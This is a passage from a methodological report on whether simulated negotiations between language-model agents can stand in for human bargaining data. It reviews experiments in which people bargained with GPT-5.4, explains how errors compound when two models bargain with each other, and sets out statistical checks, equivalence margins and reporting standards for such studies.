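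This report earlier cited a score of 10 correct directions out of 12 as support for screening ideas, which was a mistake. Manning and colleagues had no human participants. They asked GPT-4 to predict the results of their simulations, and 10 of its 12 predictions had the right sign, though on average they were 13 times too large. These results show that running a simulation gives different answers from asking the model for a forecast, but not that either agrees with people.

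Anchoring, the effect of an opening figure on the final price, looks more promising. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), sellers who opened high got higher prices, in line with earlier research on people. Oh and colleagues found that the price of a camera fell when the buyer made the first offer. But any model that tends to meet in the middle will show an effect in the right direction. If a buyer offers 40 and the two sides split the difference, a seller who opens at 60 gets 50, and one who opens at 80 gets 60. A more useful test is whether the effect is as large as it is in people and weakens under the same conditions.

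A link between opening and final offers also does not prove that the opening caused the outcome. Liang and Xu found that final payments were closely related to the opening offer when the buyer went first, and less closely when the seller did. But the buyers knew how many customers to expect, and their opening offers varied with that number. A buyer who expected 80 customers had reason to propose a larger order at the start and to agree to one at the end. To isolate anchoring, a researcher would have to assign the opening offer at random.

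Anger is harder to simulate because a prompt can change both a buyer's wording and its decisions. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers told to be angry drew the largest concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers made the most deals and drew the smallest concessions. This fits the idea that anger can win concessions at the risk of a breakdown, but the deals may have failed either because sellers responded badly to the angry wording or because the buyers refused good offers. Sending sellers the same offers in angry or neutral wording would separate the two explanations, and human sellers could receive the same messages for comparison. The study's correlation of −0.52 between concessions and deal rates is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 combinations of emotion and role.

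Evidence on power is even more limited. Shah and colleagues varied the seller's bargaining position in the house sale, but only for the models, so there is no human effect to compare with the models' results.

When researchers study the effect of gender, a model may reproduce a stereotype. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) had four models advise job candidates who differed only in gender. The models recommended higher salaries for men and steered women towards flexible hours and caregiving benefits. Stereotypes might also lead a model told to negotiate as a woman to make lower demands, and a researcher could mistake this for a finding about women. Cui and colleagues found that models were markedly worse at reproducing experiments on race, gender and ethics.

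Human data on the same question can be too sparse to settle it. In the *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* experiment, 93 per cent of men and 92 per cent of women accepted a proposal that a language model had written for them. With about 70 people in each group, the odds of acceptance for men could have been anything from a third of those for women to five times as high. A simulation showing a sizeable gender gap in either direction would have been consistent with that result.

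## What changes when neither bargainer is a person

Besides bargaining differently from people, two language models earn no money from the deal, don't get angry, and usually have no past or future dealings with each other, and neither faces a human being. If people's bargaining depends on these things, a simulated pair leaves out some of the causes of the behaviour it is supposed to represent. Experiments in which people bargain with a model, or with a partner they believe is one, give some idea of how much this matters.

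### People against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues tested this directly in the Osaka experiment, in which 78 participants played the three-stage game over 100 points, with delay factors of 0.6 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. Everyone played ten rounds and drew a new role each time. The experiment paid each participant a 500-yen fee plus 40 yen per point earned in one randomly chosen round.

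The participants were in three groups of 26. The first group bargained with each other. The second group bargained with GPT-5.4, knowing that it was a model and that its points would not affect anyone's pay. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but there was a 50 per cent chance that a participant's pay would depend on the points the model had won in the same role against somebody else, so the model's points could affect another person's pay.

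| | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | Same, but the model's points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Games ending in impasse | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Fu and colleagues estimate that people offered other people 3.8 points more than they offered GPT-5.4, after adjusting for the round and the participants' characteristics (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 7). Practice had a larger effect. Proposers in all three groups lowered their opening offers by about 0.9 points a round, or more than 8 points between the first round and the tenth.

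The groups differed more in what happened after a refusal. When one person refused another's opening offer, 11 of the 15 games ended in impasse. In the second group only 5 of 38 did, and in all five a person had refused GPT-5.4's offer. When the model refused, its counteroffers were so generous that every game ended in a deal.

People accepted low offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as from other people, but the comparison is limited because people's low offers varied while the model almost always offered 40. Nobody knows whether participants would have accepted 25 from the model. In the last five rounds, they were significantly more likely to refuse a low offer from a person than one from the model, though there were few refusals by then. Fu and colleagues also cite a repeated ultimatum game, run by Borthakur and coworkers, in which people instead rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI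 more often than comparable offers from a person.

The result of another comparison follows mostly from the game's arithmetic. All 18 people who refused GPT-5.4's opening offer then made a counteroffer that would have left them worse off than accepting, compared with 11 of the 15 who refused a person's. Fu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant. However, someone who refuses an offer of 40 can get at most 0.4 × 100 = 40 in the next stage, even by demanding everything, so refusing the model's usual offer could almost never leave them better off.

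Those refusals show that some people will give up money to reject a machine's offer, even when nobody receives the machine's points. But they seem to do it with less feeling. Participants who faced GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced people, and fewer of them said they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers.

### When the model's points can pay a person

The payment rule changed acceptance the most. People refused 18 of GPT-5.4's 129 low offers when its points were worthless, but only 3 of 126 when the points might pay another participant. The difference remains significant after accounting for each person making several of these decisions. Self-interest doesn't explain it, because a participant's own points counted only half the time in the third group, so refusing cost them half as much on average and should, if anything, have been more common.

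The most natural explanation is that people were reluctant to take money from a stranger who had done nothing wrong, but the evidence for this is imperfect. Participants read only that their own pay might depend on a model's earnings, and had to work out for themselves that someone else's pay might depend on the game they were playing. In a survey afterwards, most seemed to have understood this, but many said it had not affected their decisions much.

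The same rule did not make people more generous when they moved first. Fu and colleagues suggest that first movers' strong position outweighed any concern for the person who might benefit, while responders deciding whether to refuse could see the harm more clearly.

### The effect of the label alone

Participants in Osaka knew they faced a model and saw how it played for up to ten rounds, so their lower offers could have been a response to that knowledge or to its play. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, separated the two by using only human players. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two members could agree on a split without the third. Screens labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players did not know their own label.

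In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18 per cent less. "Human" players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". People made all the decisions under the same rules, so believing that an opponent is an AI must be enough to lower offers. Godazgar and colleagues kept each group together for all ten rounds, and found little sign that the gap closed as players got to know one another. It also made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a human, which agrees with the opening offers in Osaka.

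The label mostly affected who got the money. People earned an average of £0.81 per round in groups where everyone was labelled "Human" and £0.77 where everyone was labelled "AI", so believing that the other players were all AIs made little difference to average earnings. Three-player groups bargaining over a fixed sum are very different from a sale between two parties, but the result suggests that the belief affects how a mixed group divides the money more than it affects the total.

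### What this means for data from two models

Every game had at least one person in it, so none of these figures measures the error of a simulation in which models play both bargainers. The 3.8 points reflect how people treat a model. People would still have offered GPT-5.4 less even if it had predicted perfectly what they offer each other.

Simulated negotiations aren't necessarily inaccurate just because the models have no money at stake and don't get angry. Models learn from text by people who did have money at stake and did lose their tempers, so they might write what such people would write without sharing their situation. Researchers can test this by examining the models' output. For instance, the effects of people's anger depend on circumstances. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment in which expressing anger won concessions only from counterparts who had poor alternatives. A simulation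 that reproduced that pattern would be useful even if the model felt no anger.

The experiments show that some causes of human behaviour lie outside the conversation. In Osaka, changing who might get paid cut refusals from 14 to 2 per cent, although the bargaining rules and the offers stayed the same. Fu and colleagues describe a prompt for GPT-5.4 that contained the rules, the model's role, the stage and the earlier offers, but apparently nothing about payment. The model's acceptance of low offers hardly changed, falling from 83 to 81 per cent. A researcher can add a sentence about payment to the prompt, but the model's response is then a guess about how people react to money, and that guess needs checking.

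Past dealings raise the same problem because they affect how people negotiate later. Vaccaro and Curhan cite evidence that negotiators who are satisfied with one negotiation do better financially in the next. Agents start each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones, so a simulation of a buyer and seller who meet every month has to include the history that real ones would remember.

Vaccaro and Curhan would accept either human–AI or human–human samples for calibration, but the two are not interchangeable. Correcting the estimate with data from people who knew they faced a model would move it towards how people treat models, so estimating how people treat each other requires data from pairs of people.

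### Supply contracts with a model

In *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with language models playing suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the outcomes in most conditions resembled established results from negotiations between two people.

The exception arose when the retailer bore the inventory risk (the loss on any unsold goods) and the parties could exchange only structured offers. The models then secured higher wholesale prices and took more of the surplus. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that the risk worries a person, who without free conversation cannot argue for a lower price in return for bearing it. If so, replacing the human retailer with a second model would remove that worry.

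Vaccaro and Curhan list Chen and Huang's experiment among those that found strong connections between human and AI negotiation, and the Osaka experiment among those that found important differences. The two results are easier to reconcile than this grouping suggests. Chen and Huang compared final contracts with existing benchmarks, and a 4-point difference in opening offers, on a scale of 100, could easily go undetected in such a comparison. In the Osaka experiment, too, the first two groups did not differ significantly in the stage at which the parties agreed.

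Neither experiment shows how two models would have bargained with each other. If a human retailer refuses a bad contract and the model supplier then improves it, the human's refusal is part of the reason the final terms look human.

### Errors that grow when both sides are models

Testing a model against people, one role at a time, can miss a large error that appears when models fill both roles. In an invented example, a proposer offers a responder 30, 40 or 50 points out of 100.

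| Offer | 30 | 40 | 50 | All of people's offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people make it | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| How often people accept it | 60% | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| How often the model accepts it | 50% | 98% | 100% | 84% |

When the model responds to people's offers, it accepts 84 per cent of them, the same rate as human responders, so this test shows no error. If the model always offers 40 as a proposer, people accept 90 per cent of its offers, 6 points above the human rate. But when it bargains with a copy of itself, the copy receives only offers of 40 and accepts 98 per cent of them. The error is then 14 points, more than the two one-sided errors combined, because the model always makes an offer that it accepts more often than people do.

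GPT-5.4 probably behaves like this. In Osaka, people refused 15 of 130 opening offers from other people and 18 of 130 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 refused 20 of 130 from people. By those counts, the model resembles a human bargainer in both roles. Fu and colleagues also asked it, outside the experiment, to respond 100 times to every possible offer from 0 to 100. It accepted 30 per cent of the time at 24, 62 per cent at 30 and 98 per cent at 38, and almost always from 39 upwards. It usually offered 40. Two copies would therefore settle on 60 and 40 at the first attempt in nearly every game, whereas human pairs failed to agree in one game out of twelve. The simulated games would contain almost no data on what follows a refusal.

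In a longer negotiation, overly generous concessions can also go unpunished. A person who receives a generous early offer may hold out for a better one, and a seller who loses money this way has a reason to concede less. If the other side accepts at once, the seller has no such reason, and the transcript contains no sign that the offer was a mistake. This may have helped GPT-4o, which made generous offers in the three-player trading game. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in a group, so their data can't show whether people would have accepted those offers or pressed for more.

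Errors can compound in the other direction too. A model that makes slightly fewer concessions than people do might reach normal deals with human partners, who give way when it doesn't, but reach an impasse with a copy of itself that concedes just as little.

### Where variety comes from

GPT-5.4's 128 identical opening offers suggest that simulated dyads will vary too little, but an experiment in *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, suggests the opposite. Each participant wrote one prompt for an AI agent that would buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell one. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Participants could test both prompts as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won from other people's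 agents.

Other participants negotiated the same sale in pairs, with each other. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports "if anything, greater dispersion" in the agents' outcomes than in the human ones. Better models made little difference to the results.

Both findings can be true because they concern different sources of variation. For a set of simulated negotiations,

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the averages of different prompts.

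Repeated runs of one pair of prompts vary only because of randomness in how the models pick their words. Suppose car prices have a standard deviation of $200 across runs of the same pair, and the average price has a standard deviation of $800 across pairs. Prices across all the runs then have a standard deviation of √(200² + 800²), or about $825. If prices agreed by human pairs had a standard deviation of $700, a researcher who used one pair of prompts would greatly underestimate that variation, and one who collected prompts from many people would slightly overestimate it.

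Everyone in the car experiment had the same goal, so outcomes varied largely because of how participants pursued it in writing. Imas and colleagues found that numerical summaries of the text explained about 63 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent, although the agents had no information about these characteristics.

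Small changes in a prompt's wording can unintentionally change the offers a model makes. When Fu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for opening offers again, but also asked it to explain its reasoning, the share of offers at exactly 40 fell from 98 to 75 per cent, and a tenth of the offers were 16, the figure that game theory predicts. The added variety did not make the offers more human, since only one of the 390 opening offers people made in the experiment was 16. Varying the personas doesn't reliably produce human-like variety either. In the jersey dispute, models given a realistic range of personalities still varied less in anger than people did.

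Even if the spread of results is realistic, the people whose agents do best may not be those who would do best in person. Imas and colleagues found that the links between people's traits and their agents' results were sometimes the reverse of those in human pairs. Writing good instructions is a separate skill, which they call "machine fluency", and someone who haggles badly in person may be good at it. A researcher who collects prompts from 200 people to make simulated dyads more varied still has to recruit those people, and measures how they instruct an agent rather than how they bargain.

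## Checks to make before drawing conclusions about people

A researcher can test most of the disputed points before relying on simulated dyads. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether sellers get higher prices when they know a second buyer is waiting. The checks below are in roughly the order the researcher would run them.

### State the claim and the population

The claim that "simulated sellers behave like people" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that the simulation estimates, to within $2, how much a second buyer raises the average price when American adults haggle by text with strangers over used goods. Writing the claim down before running the simulation stops the researcher from switching later to a measure on which the models happened to do well. It also specifies which people the human data must come from. If nobody can recruit such people, the claim can't be confirmed,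 and the simulation can only suggest ideas.

Researchers also need to check that the human participants wrote their own messages. Psychological Science's *Submission Guidelines* (2026) require researchers who run unsupervised online studies to explain how they prevented or detected AI-generated responses, or why they didn't need to. If participants in text bargaining paste the other side's messages into a chatbot and send its replies, the human data become more like the model's, and the simulation looks more accurate than it is.

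### Test the agents before comparing them with people

The next check is whether each agent understands its own position. Before the bargaining, the researcher can show it pairs of outcomes and ask which is worth more to it. A buyer with a limit of 60 should prefer no deal to a price of 65. Afterwards, the researcher can count the deals that broke a reservation price and the times an agent gave up an issue it valued for one it didn't. In the jersey dispute, Kwon and colleagues noticed that models sometimes bargained in ways that didn't fit the priorities in their prompts. People make such mistakes too, so the researcher should compare the agents' error rate with the human rate. If the agents do much worse, they are in effect negotiating a different problem from the one people faced, and the researcher should change the prompt or the model before continuing.

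Some simulated negotiations break down for technical reasons, and the researcher has to decide in advance how to count them. Suppose that of 100 simulated negotiations, 84 end in a deal, 6 end in an impasse and 10 stop because the controlling program can't read a message. The deal rate is 84 per cent if the researcher counts the broken runs as impasses and 93 per cent if they are dropped.

Persona prompts need a test of behaviour as well as a questionnaire. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon and colleagues adopted an existing method that describes personality with adjectives and had agreed closely with personality tests. But a model told that it is "very agreeable" can give agreeable answers on a questionnaire just by repeating its instructions. It is more informative to have people who don't know the settings rate the transcripts for both the intended trait and traits that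 should have stayed the same. If the "warm" sellers also seem less determined, warmth may not be the reason for a lower price.

Two further tests show whether the agents respond to the right things. The first is to raise the buyer's limit from 60 to 80, which should raise prices. If prices don't rise, the simulation is not responding to the situation. The second is to change the buyer's initials, which should not affect prices. If it does, incidental wording affects the results and could also explain an apparent effect of the second buyer.

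The scenario should be new, because a model may have memorised a published one. The researcher can also ask the model to identify the exercise and state its usual result. When Shao and colleagues did this for one of their climate experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the study in all 20 attempts but did not reproduce its main published figure. Recognition alone is a reason for caution, but a model that can state the result should not be tested on that scenario. The researcher can also change the points so that the usual settlement becomes a bad deal for both sides. Agents that still agree to it are probably repeating something they have read.

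### How much do people differ from other people?

Two groups of people never bargain in exactly the same way, so the researcher needs to know how much human samples usually differ. To estimate this, the researcher can split the human dyads at random into two halves, measure the difference between them, and repeat this at least a thousand times. If 78 of 100 human dyads reach a deal, the two halves will have deal rates at least 8 points apart in nearly half of the splits. A simulated deal rate that differs from that of one half by 8 points is therefore within the usual variation between human samples. For a fair comparison, the simulated sample should contain 50 dyads, like each half.

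Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, applied this check to 85 people's answers on two attitude scales and got opposite results on two measures. The first measure was the distance between distributions of answers, which runs from 0 to 1. On one scale, two halves of the human sample were typically 0.05 apart, while the simulated answers were on average 0.19 from the human ones, so the simulations clearly failed. The second measure was the correlation between the scales. When Cummins used one half of the people to estimate the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, and the simulations' median error was 0.26. The simulations did about as well as people, mainly because a correlation estimated from so few people is imprecise. When two halves of a human sample differ this much, the sample is too small to judge any model.

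In negotiation research, the two halves should not share participants. Splitting the data by individual instead of by pair would put a buyer in one half and the seller from the same deal in the other, making the halves look too similar. In the Osaka experiment, each group's 130 games came from only 26 people who kept changing partners, so even a random split by game would put the same people in both halves.

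### Testing for a match

Suppose that 78 of 100 human dyads and 84 of 100 simulated dyads reach a deal. The difference is 6 points, and its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 0.055, or 5.5 points.

The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but that doesn't show that the groups match, because even a large difference can fail to reach significance in a small sample. With only ten dyads in each group, deal rates of 80 and 50 per cent would not differ significantly.

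An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. One tests whether the simulated rate could be too high by the full margin, and the other whether it could be too low. Both tests succeed when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. Here the interval is

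6 ± 1.645 × 5.5, or about −3 to 15 points.

With an equivalence margin of 10 points, the data rule out a simulated rate that is 10 points too low but not one that is 10 points too high. The result is inconclusive because the researcher has shown neither a significant difference between the two groups nor their equivalence.

Adding simulated dyads helps only a little. If the deal rates stayed the same, an unlimited number would narrow the interval to about −1 to 13. Bringing the upper end below 10 would also take about 290 human dyads.

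The same test works for effects. Suppose a second buyer raises the price by $4 among people and by $3 in the simulation, and each of the four groups has 100 dyads and a standard deviation of $5. The difference between the effects is −$1, with a 90 per cent interval from about −$2.60 to $0.60. Because the interval extends below −$2, the simulation has not met the $2 tolerance in the original claim, even though the estimated effects differ by only $1.

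The conclusion depends on the margin, which Shao and colleagues say should be based on the intended use. If a researcher would plan the same human study whether 74 or 84 per cent of pairs reached a deal, a margin of 10 percentage points is reasonable. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests models that label text, instead sets the margin at a fraction, such as half, of the usual disagreement between human labellers. This approach is harder to justify when the margin is based on differences between samples of negotiating pairs, because small samples differ more, so the researcher with the least data would get the widest margin.

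A very strict margin may be unaffordable. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives 0.05 standard deviations as a typical margin for standardised effects. For an experiment with two equal groups, the formula that Shao and colleagues give for the smallest human sample with which a separate simulation could pass is

participants per group > 2 × (1.645/margin)².

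This comes to 136 per group for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, 540 for 0.1 and about 2,165 for 0.05. If the outcome is a price, these are numbers of dyads, so a margin of 0.05 means about 8,660 people across both groups.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the test almost useless. If someone could pick a convenient margin for each of the 156 survey comparisons afterwards, Shao and colleagues would expect about 49 comparisons in which a simulation that ignored the treatments passed and the forecast of no effect failed. With margins chosen beforehand, they would expect fewer than two.

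### Compare the process and the effects too

A match on one measure is weak evidence of a match on others. In Cummins's data, the simulations that were better at ranking people on one of the two scales were slightly worse at estimating its correlation with the other. A researcher who wants to explain why a second buyer raises prices therefore has to compare simulated and human negotiations on the steps in between, such as how far sellers lower their price after a refusal and how often buyers walk away. If these don't match, the simulation can't support the explanation, even if it reproduces the price effect.

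The researcher should also decide beforehand which measures have to pass. If a match on any one measure counts as a success, each added measure makes a false success more likely. Requiring all of them to pass reduces that risk.

Hullman and colleagues describe two shortcuts that can't replace these comparisons. One is to show that readers can't tell simulated transcripts from human ones, but someone who reads a single transcript can't notice that the other 99 are nearly the same. The other is to ask the model why it made an offer and judge whether the explanation sounds human, but models' explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that changed their answers.

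### Vary the model, the wording and the temperature

A simulated result supports a conclusion about people only if it doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. Cummins simulated the 85 participants in 252 ways, changing the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information and how the questions were presented. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest match was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. The correlation was zero when the temperature was 0.5 and −0.18 when it was 1.5.

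Cummins then repeated a well-known demonstration that a model could reproduce the associations between Americans' political attitudes and backgrounds. The pattern of associations in the original simulation correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. Under 53 alternative set-ups that produced usable data, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. These were surveys, and Cummins warns against assuming that the results carry over to simulations of interacting agents. But a dialogue involves more choices than a survey, including the number of turns and who speaks first.

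Running the second-buyer study with three models, three prompt wordings and two temperatures would make 18 versions. The researcher should report all of them, ideally in a specification curve, a chart that orders the results by size and shows which settings produced each one. If the second buyer raises prices in some versions and lowers them in others, the simulation does not establish how a second buyer affects prices. Agreement between versions is more encouraging, but models trained on similar text can make the same error.

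Researchers should not pad their selection of models with weak ones. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers, and ten did worse than a guess that every answer was equally common. Temperature is becoming harder to vary. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that some newer models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set it. With those models, researchers can vary the reasoning effort instead.

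### Mixed dyads and the unit of analysis

Pairing models with people helps to locate an error. The researcher needs to pair human buyers with model sellers and model buyers with human sellers, alongside the all-human and all-model pairs. If prices are wrong only when the model sells, the fault is probably in how it plays the seller. If both kinds of mixed pair produce results like those of the all-human pairs but the all-model pairs don't, the errors compound when two copies of the model negotiate with each other.

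People treat a partner differently when they think it is an AI, which can distort comparisons between all-human pairs and pairs of a person and a model. An honest solution is to tell all participants that their partner may be a person or a model. But people in all-human pairs may then bargain differently than they would if they were sure their partner was a person. A separate group who know they are facing a person can show how much this uncertainty matters.

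Whatever the pairing, the dyad remains the unit of analysis, so 100 sales between 200 bargainers count as 100 prices. Partners partly agree in their ratings of the experience, so the effective number of ratings is between 100 and 200. If partners' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, 200 ratings estimate the average as precisely as 200/1.5, or about 133, independent ones.

Simulations add another level, because repeated runs of the same two prompts are not new pairs of people. In the earlier invented car sales, prices had a standard deviation of $200 between runs of the same prompts and $800 between the averages of different pairs of prompts. With 20 pairs of prompts and 100 runs of each, the standard error of the average price is √(800²/20 + 200²/2,000), or about $179. A researcher who treated the 2,000 runs as independent would get $18, which is far too small. Running the same prompts more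 times would barely reduce the true standard error, so the researcher would need more pairs of prompts.

### Hold out scenarios and register the plan

If researchers try many settings, one will probably fit the human data by luck. In Cummins's first study, at least one simulation beat the human half of the sample in 99.7 per cent of the splits, although on average fewer than half of the simulations did. Cummins therefore advises researchers to choose a set-up using one part of the human data and test it on another.

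If the claim covers other scenarios, the test needs new scenarios as well as new people. One set-up, GPT-3.5 with full personal information and a temperature of 1.5, did worse than about three-quarters of the alternatives in Cummins's first study and best of all in the second. As Manning and Horton did with their games, the researcher should draw the scenarios for the final test at random from a defined population, and should not look at the human results for these until the prompt is final. A failure on this test counts against the claim. If the researcher then adjusts the prompt, the next test needs new scenarios, because the old ones have become training material.

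The number of scenarios tested limits how far the result generalises. If a simulation passed in 4 out of 4 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still fail in up to 53 per cent of the scenarios they were drawn from, at 95 per cent confidence. If it passed in 20 out of 20, that upper limit would fall to 14 per cent.

Preregistration, which means filing a dated public plan before collecting the data, lets others check that the researcher kept to these rules. The plan should contain the claim, the margin, the settings, the list of held-out scenarios and the rule for handling broken runs. Researchers should then archive the exact version of each model, the prompts, the code and every transcript. Companies change and withdraw models, so the transcripts may be the only part of the experiment that anyone can examine later. If a model is open, keeping a copy of its weights lets others run it again.

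### Reporting rules

The main reporting standard is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist. Feuerriegel and colleagues developed it by polling experts in two rounds, with 80 taking part in the second. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included. The items cover the model's version and date of access, its settings, the number of runs, the exact prompts, human checks on the output and code sharing. Researchers also have to say in the template whether they planned changes to a prompt in advance or made them after seeing interim results.

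The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues makes three items optional that matter a great deal for simulated dyads: conversation transcripts, comparison with other models, and the risk that the model has seen the test materials. A study could complete every required item without addressing any of them. Feuerriegel and colleagues designed the checklist to make research transparent, not to prescribe how to do it, so a completed form doesn't show that a simulation resembles people.

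Psychological Science accepts research that uses language models to understand people, but authors must explain specifically how the model bears on human psychology, not just assert that AI might be informative. Any claim that two groups do not differ needs suitable statistics, such as an equivalence test. The journal also requires public data and analysis code unless there is a good reason to withhold them, and its editors rerun the analysis before final acceptance. A call for papers from the journal, linked to these guidelines, is stricter. It requires a fully reproducible pipeline and rules out closed commercial models as part of a technical workflow. None of these rules deals specifically with negotiation.

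### Which checks does each use need?

Few projects need every check. The less a conclusion depends on the simulation, the less the researcher has to prove about it.

| Use | Checks needed | Human dyads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a design | Private values and priorities, broken runs | A small pilot before the main study |
| Generating hypotheses | The same, plus persona prompts and several models and wordings | A new experiment for each idea pursued |
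| Estimating with calibration | Claim and population, separate data for choosing the prompt, analysis by dyad, a registered plan and archive | A random sample with matched simulations |
| Replacing people | All of them | Enough to show equivalence in held-out scenarios |

Debugging a study's instructions needs the fewest checks because a mistake wastes an afternoon at most. If two agents can't tell when the negotiation is over, the instructions probably need rewriting. A smooth run is less informative, since models can follow long instructions that would confuse people.

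When researchers use simulations to screen hypotheses, the human experiment that follows protects them from drawing false conclusions. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) accepts simulation for early exploration, as long as researchers then validate the results with members of the group being studied. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulations' predictions alongside the human results. With enough of these reports, researchers would know how often screening picks the right ideas in their field.

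Calibration doesn't require an equivalence test or realistic dialogue, because the human sample corrects the model's average error. A poor model mostly makes the estimate less precise. The human dyads must still come from the population the claim is about, or the correction will be for a different population.

Replacement needs the most human data, which defeats much of its purpose unless researchers can reuse the simulation many times afterwards. For example, researchers with a population of 200 sales scenarios might test 20 on people and leave the other 180 to the models. If each test took 290 human dyads, they would need 11,600 people. Even if the simulation passed every test, it could be wrong in about 25 of the remaining 180 scenarios. Testing average accuracy across scenarios takes far fewer people. Manning and Horton needed 4,500 for 1,500 games, but a good average doesn't show which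 of the untested scenarios the models get wrong.
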